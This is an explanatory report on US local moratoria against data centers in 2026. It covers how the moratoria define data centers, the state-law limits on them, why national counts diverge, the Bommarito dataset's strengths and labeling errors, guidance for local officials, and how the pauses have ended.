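Fifty-nine percent of the moratoria don't define a data center, so a developer could argue that a "server farm" isn't one. About 20 percent describe what the facility does, 14 percent group data centers with related uses such as cryptocurrency mines, and 7.5 percent apply only above a certain size.

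Local governments also borrowed one another's wording. In Michigan, Marengo and Big Rapids townships adopted pauses a day apart with the same terms. In Ohio, Norton and Jerome Township both define data centers by a federal industry code, 518210, instead of describing them. They are in different parts of the state and few other places use the code, so they may have shared a model or an adviser.

### Why approved projects usually escaped

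Only 9 percent of the moratorium texts in Bommarito's sample expressly exempt approved projects, and 5 percent exempt applications filed before the pause. Approved projects usually went ahead anyway because state law protects vested rights even when a moratorium doesn't mention them.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, checked individual projects in places with moratoria and found that only three were likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those places. In most cases, the moratorium didn't cover the project's site, the permit it needed, or the time when it needed the permit. The estimate leaves out the Texas halt on environmental permits, and it can't count projects that developers never proposed because of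 a pause.

Local bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new data centers are going elsewhere, according to Tilton's *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (2026). CLOSUP's Michigan survey also found that pauses were more common in urban places than in rural ones.

Long pauses adopted in 2026 are more likely to affect data centers due in 2028 than those due in 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that developers have already started building about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. They expect another 62.2 gigawatts nationwide in 2028, and developers have not broken ground on most of it.

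### How state law changed the result

Zoning power made the biggest difference in whether a local government has a pause in force. Hood and Hill counties had complaints similar to those in the Michigan townships but lacked the townships' general authority over land use, and neither county has a pause in force.

A moratorium statute gives local officials clearer authority but also limits them. Wisconsin allows 12 months and one six-month extension, so Madison could not adopt a five-year moratorium like Lochbuie's. Minnesota also starts at 12 months, but extensions can bring the total to about 30 months. Washington state sets no maximum, though local officials must hold a hearing and make new findings before each renewal. Columbia Law School found no state with special procedures for data center moratoria.

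Passing a moratorium by resolution instead of ordinance is also legally riskier in some states than in others. Georgia's Supreme Court has held that a truly temporary moratorium is not a final legislative action under the state's zoning procedures law, so counties there often use resolutions. In Michigan, the state university's extension service warns that a resolution may not survive a court challenge. No Michigan appellate court had upheld a pause longer than six months by April 2026, according to Bommarito. Sterling Heights' 12-month resolution is therefore riskier in both form and length than a six-month ordinance, though some municipal lawyers consider a year defensible.

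Some states give local governments almost no power to pause data center development. New Jersey forbids nearly all moratoria, but allows one of up to six months when a health professional certifies an imminent danger to health. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that bars counties and cities from restricting data centers the state has certified as "high-impact." Some legislators sought to reverse the law because it removes local control without setting comprehensive state standards for noise or water.

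Court rulings on the pauses have been mixed. Judges struck down Imperial County's emergency pause, largely dismissed the challenge to Nashville's, and exempted one developer from Chatham County's.

### Why national counts differ

Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) reported ten new moratorium proposals in the month to 24 February, while Bommarito's inventory dates 30 entries to February. Later totals rose quickly, but they measure different things.

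Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* describes a tracker that showed 55 active moratoria in April and 183 by about August. Bommarito's inventory had 222 entries by the end of April because it includes measures that have ended and some that never passed. Totals drawn from the same tracker can also differ. In the spring, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* gave a headline figure of 69 jurisdictions, but the tracker it cited had only 50 active bans and four permanent ones. The rest were apparently proposals, expired bans and places still considering a ban.

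In *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, Chang (2026) reported more than 300 temporary and permanent bans from 2023 through the end of June 2026, most of them from 2026. In August, Aton reported that in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction, usually to allow time to write standards.

That same month, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a Heatmap count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. The newest national total of communities that have paused data centers is lower. Scripps News put it at nearly 500 in October, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two figures are compatible because Heatmap's count can include permanent zoning limits and several laws from the same town.

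State totals have the same problem. In *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, Ortiz (2026) counted at least 26 California measures since June, but that total includes proposals. For Georgia, Bommarito listed 24 entries in April, a law firm counted at least 12 pauses still in effect in June, and Georgia Tech had recorded almost 40 approved pauses by August.

The Scripps figure is the best available estimate of how many places have paused or banned data centers, but it is probably low. A rough estimate based on CLOSUP's survey puts the number of moratoria in Michigan at 260, which would be more than half of the Scripps total, and Michigan is unlikely to have so large a share. The number still in force is smaller because some pauses have ended.

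### How the Bommarito dataset works

Bommarito used AI research agents to collect documents from all 50 states, including ordinances, meeting minutes and news articles. The inventory lists each moratorium once and drops duplicate extensions. About 207 of the 222 entries cover data centers, and the rest cover battery storage, solar farms, wind farms or cryptocurrency mines. The figures on wording come from 348 texts, which cover an overlapping but not identical set of moratoria.

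According to the dataset's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, each row is a moratorium that a local government adopted. But the 34 entries in the Michigan list include a request from Detroit's council to the mayor, two township proposals that had not passed, and a catch-all row for other reported moratoria. The list has no separate entries for Marengo or Almira townships, which had both voted by the end of February.

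Some of its status labels are also out of date. Fifteen Michigan entries are labeled "Pending," but the notes describe 12 of them as active, including York, Hayes and Manchester townships. Only 18 entries are marked active or extended, while the page's summary gives 29 in force. The dataset is better for comparing terms and wording than for checking whether a pause is still in force.

### What the guides tell officials to do

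Cuyahoga County, Ohio, advises local officials to look for signs that a project is a data center before the developer says so. These include a vague label such as "technology park," a large land purchase by a limited liability company, high demand for power and water, and early contact with economic development groups. The county also suggests questions to ask the developer.

Tech Policy Press combined Cuyahoga's advice with 16 other resources. Its main suggestions for a study period are to:

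- end by-right approval, and set measurable standards for noise, landscaping and distance from homes
- ask for the name of the company that will use the building and a utility's written confirmation that it can serve the site
- require money in advance for dismantling the facility
- set penalties that can rise to the loss of a permit
- publish the final evaluation and take public comments before voting.

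It also suggests extra requirements for anyone who uses 7.48 million gallons of water a month, or about 250,000 a day. That threshold would cover the data center proposed for Augusta Township, Michigan, but not Sailfish's request in Hood County. Townships usually can't adopt some of the other suggestions, such as special electricity rates.

*25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026) is a checklist from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization. It covers what to ask, whom to involve and which policy tools to consider before construction begins. The Georgetown brief sorts moratoria into three types by their goals and characteristics. According to the brief, officials and developers could address some concerns before a moratorium through more disclosure, consultation and conservation.

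AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends pauses of at least 180 days and calls Coweta County's a strong example. But Coweta later approved Project Sail, so a pause of the recommended length doesn't guarantee the result opponents want.

Bommarito's advice is mostly about proving good faith to a judge. It calls for officials to assign the study to named staff, set milestones and begin drafting by the midpoint of the pause. Few moratoria have the safeguards the paper recommends. Only 6 percent include a waiver, for example. New Orleans has the most detailed appeal process in the sample, with a $1,000 fee, six standards and a decision within 120 days.

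### How the pauses ended

Nobody appears to have published a national count of how many pauses led to new rules, extensions, permanent bans or nothing. The closest thing is a tracker from the National League of Cities, which represents local governments. It listed 76 places that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, and at least 28 governments that had passed data center ordinances, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). It isn't clear how many of the 28 had paused first, so these figures can't show what share of pauses led to new rules.

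The league listed three permanent bans, in Monterey Park, California; St. Charles, Missouri; and Marshall County, Indiana. The last two began as fixed-term pauses, and Marshall County's original pause runs until early 2027, so "permanent" may be a mistake or reflect a later vote. The tracker listed only three places where a proposal had failed. It left out Hood County; St. Charles Parish, Louisiana; and Stokes County, North Carolina, which had all voted proposals down by the end of July.

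Bommarito identifies examples of each outcome but doesn't count them. Social Circle, Georgia, replaced its pause with special-use permits, while the pauses in Douglas and Troup counties appear to have expired without new rules. White County, Indiana, wrote some of the most detailed regulations, allowing generator tests only between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. and guaranteeing nearby homeowners' property values for 20 years. Other local governments have moved data centers from by-right approval to special or conditional use, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*.

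Of the 15 adopted pauses in the table, nine were still in force in early December and two had an unclear status. The other four led to new rules, but Mason repealed its ordinance and Hill County's checklist doesn't let the county refuse a project. The 15 are mostly prominent cases, so they can't be used to estimate a national rate. Bommarito's figure of 17 extensions among 98 measures is likely to rise, because many of the pauses had not reached their first deadline when the count ended in April.
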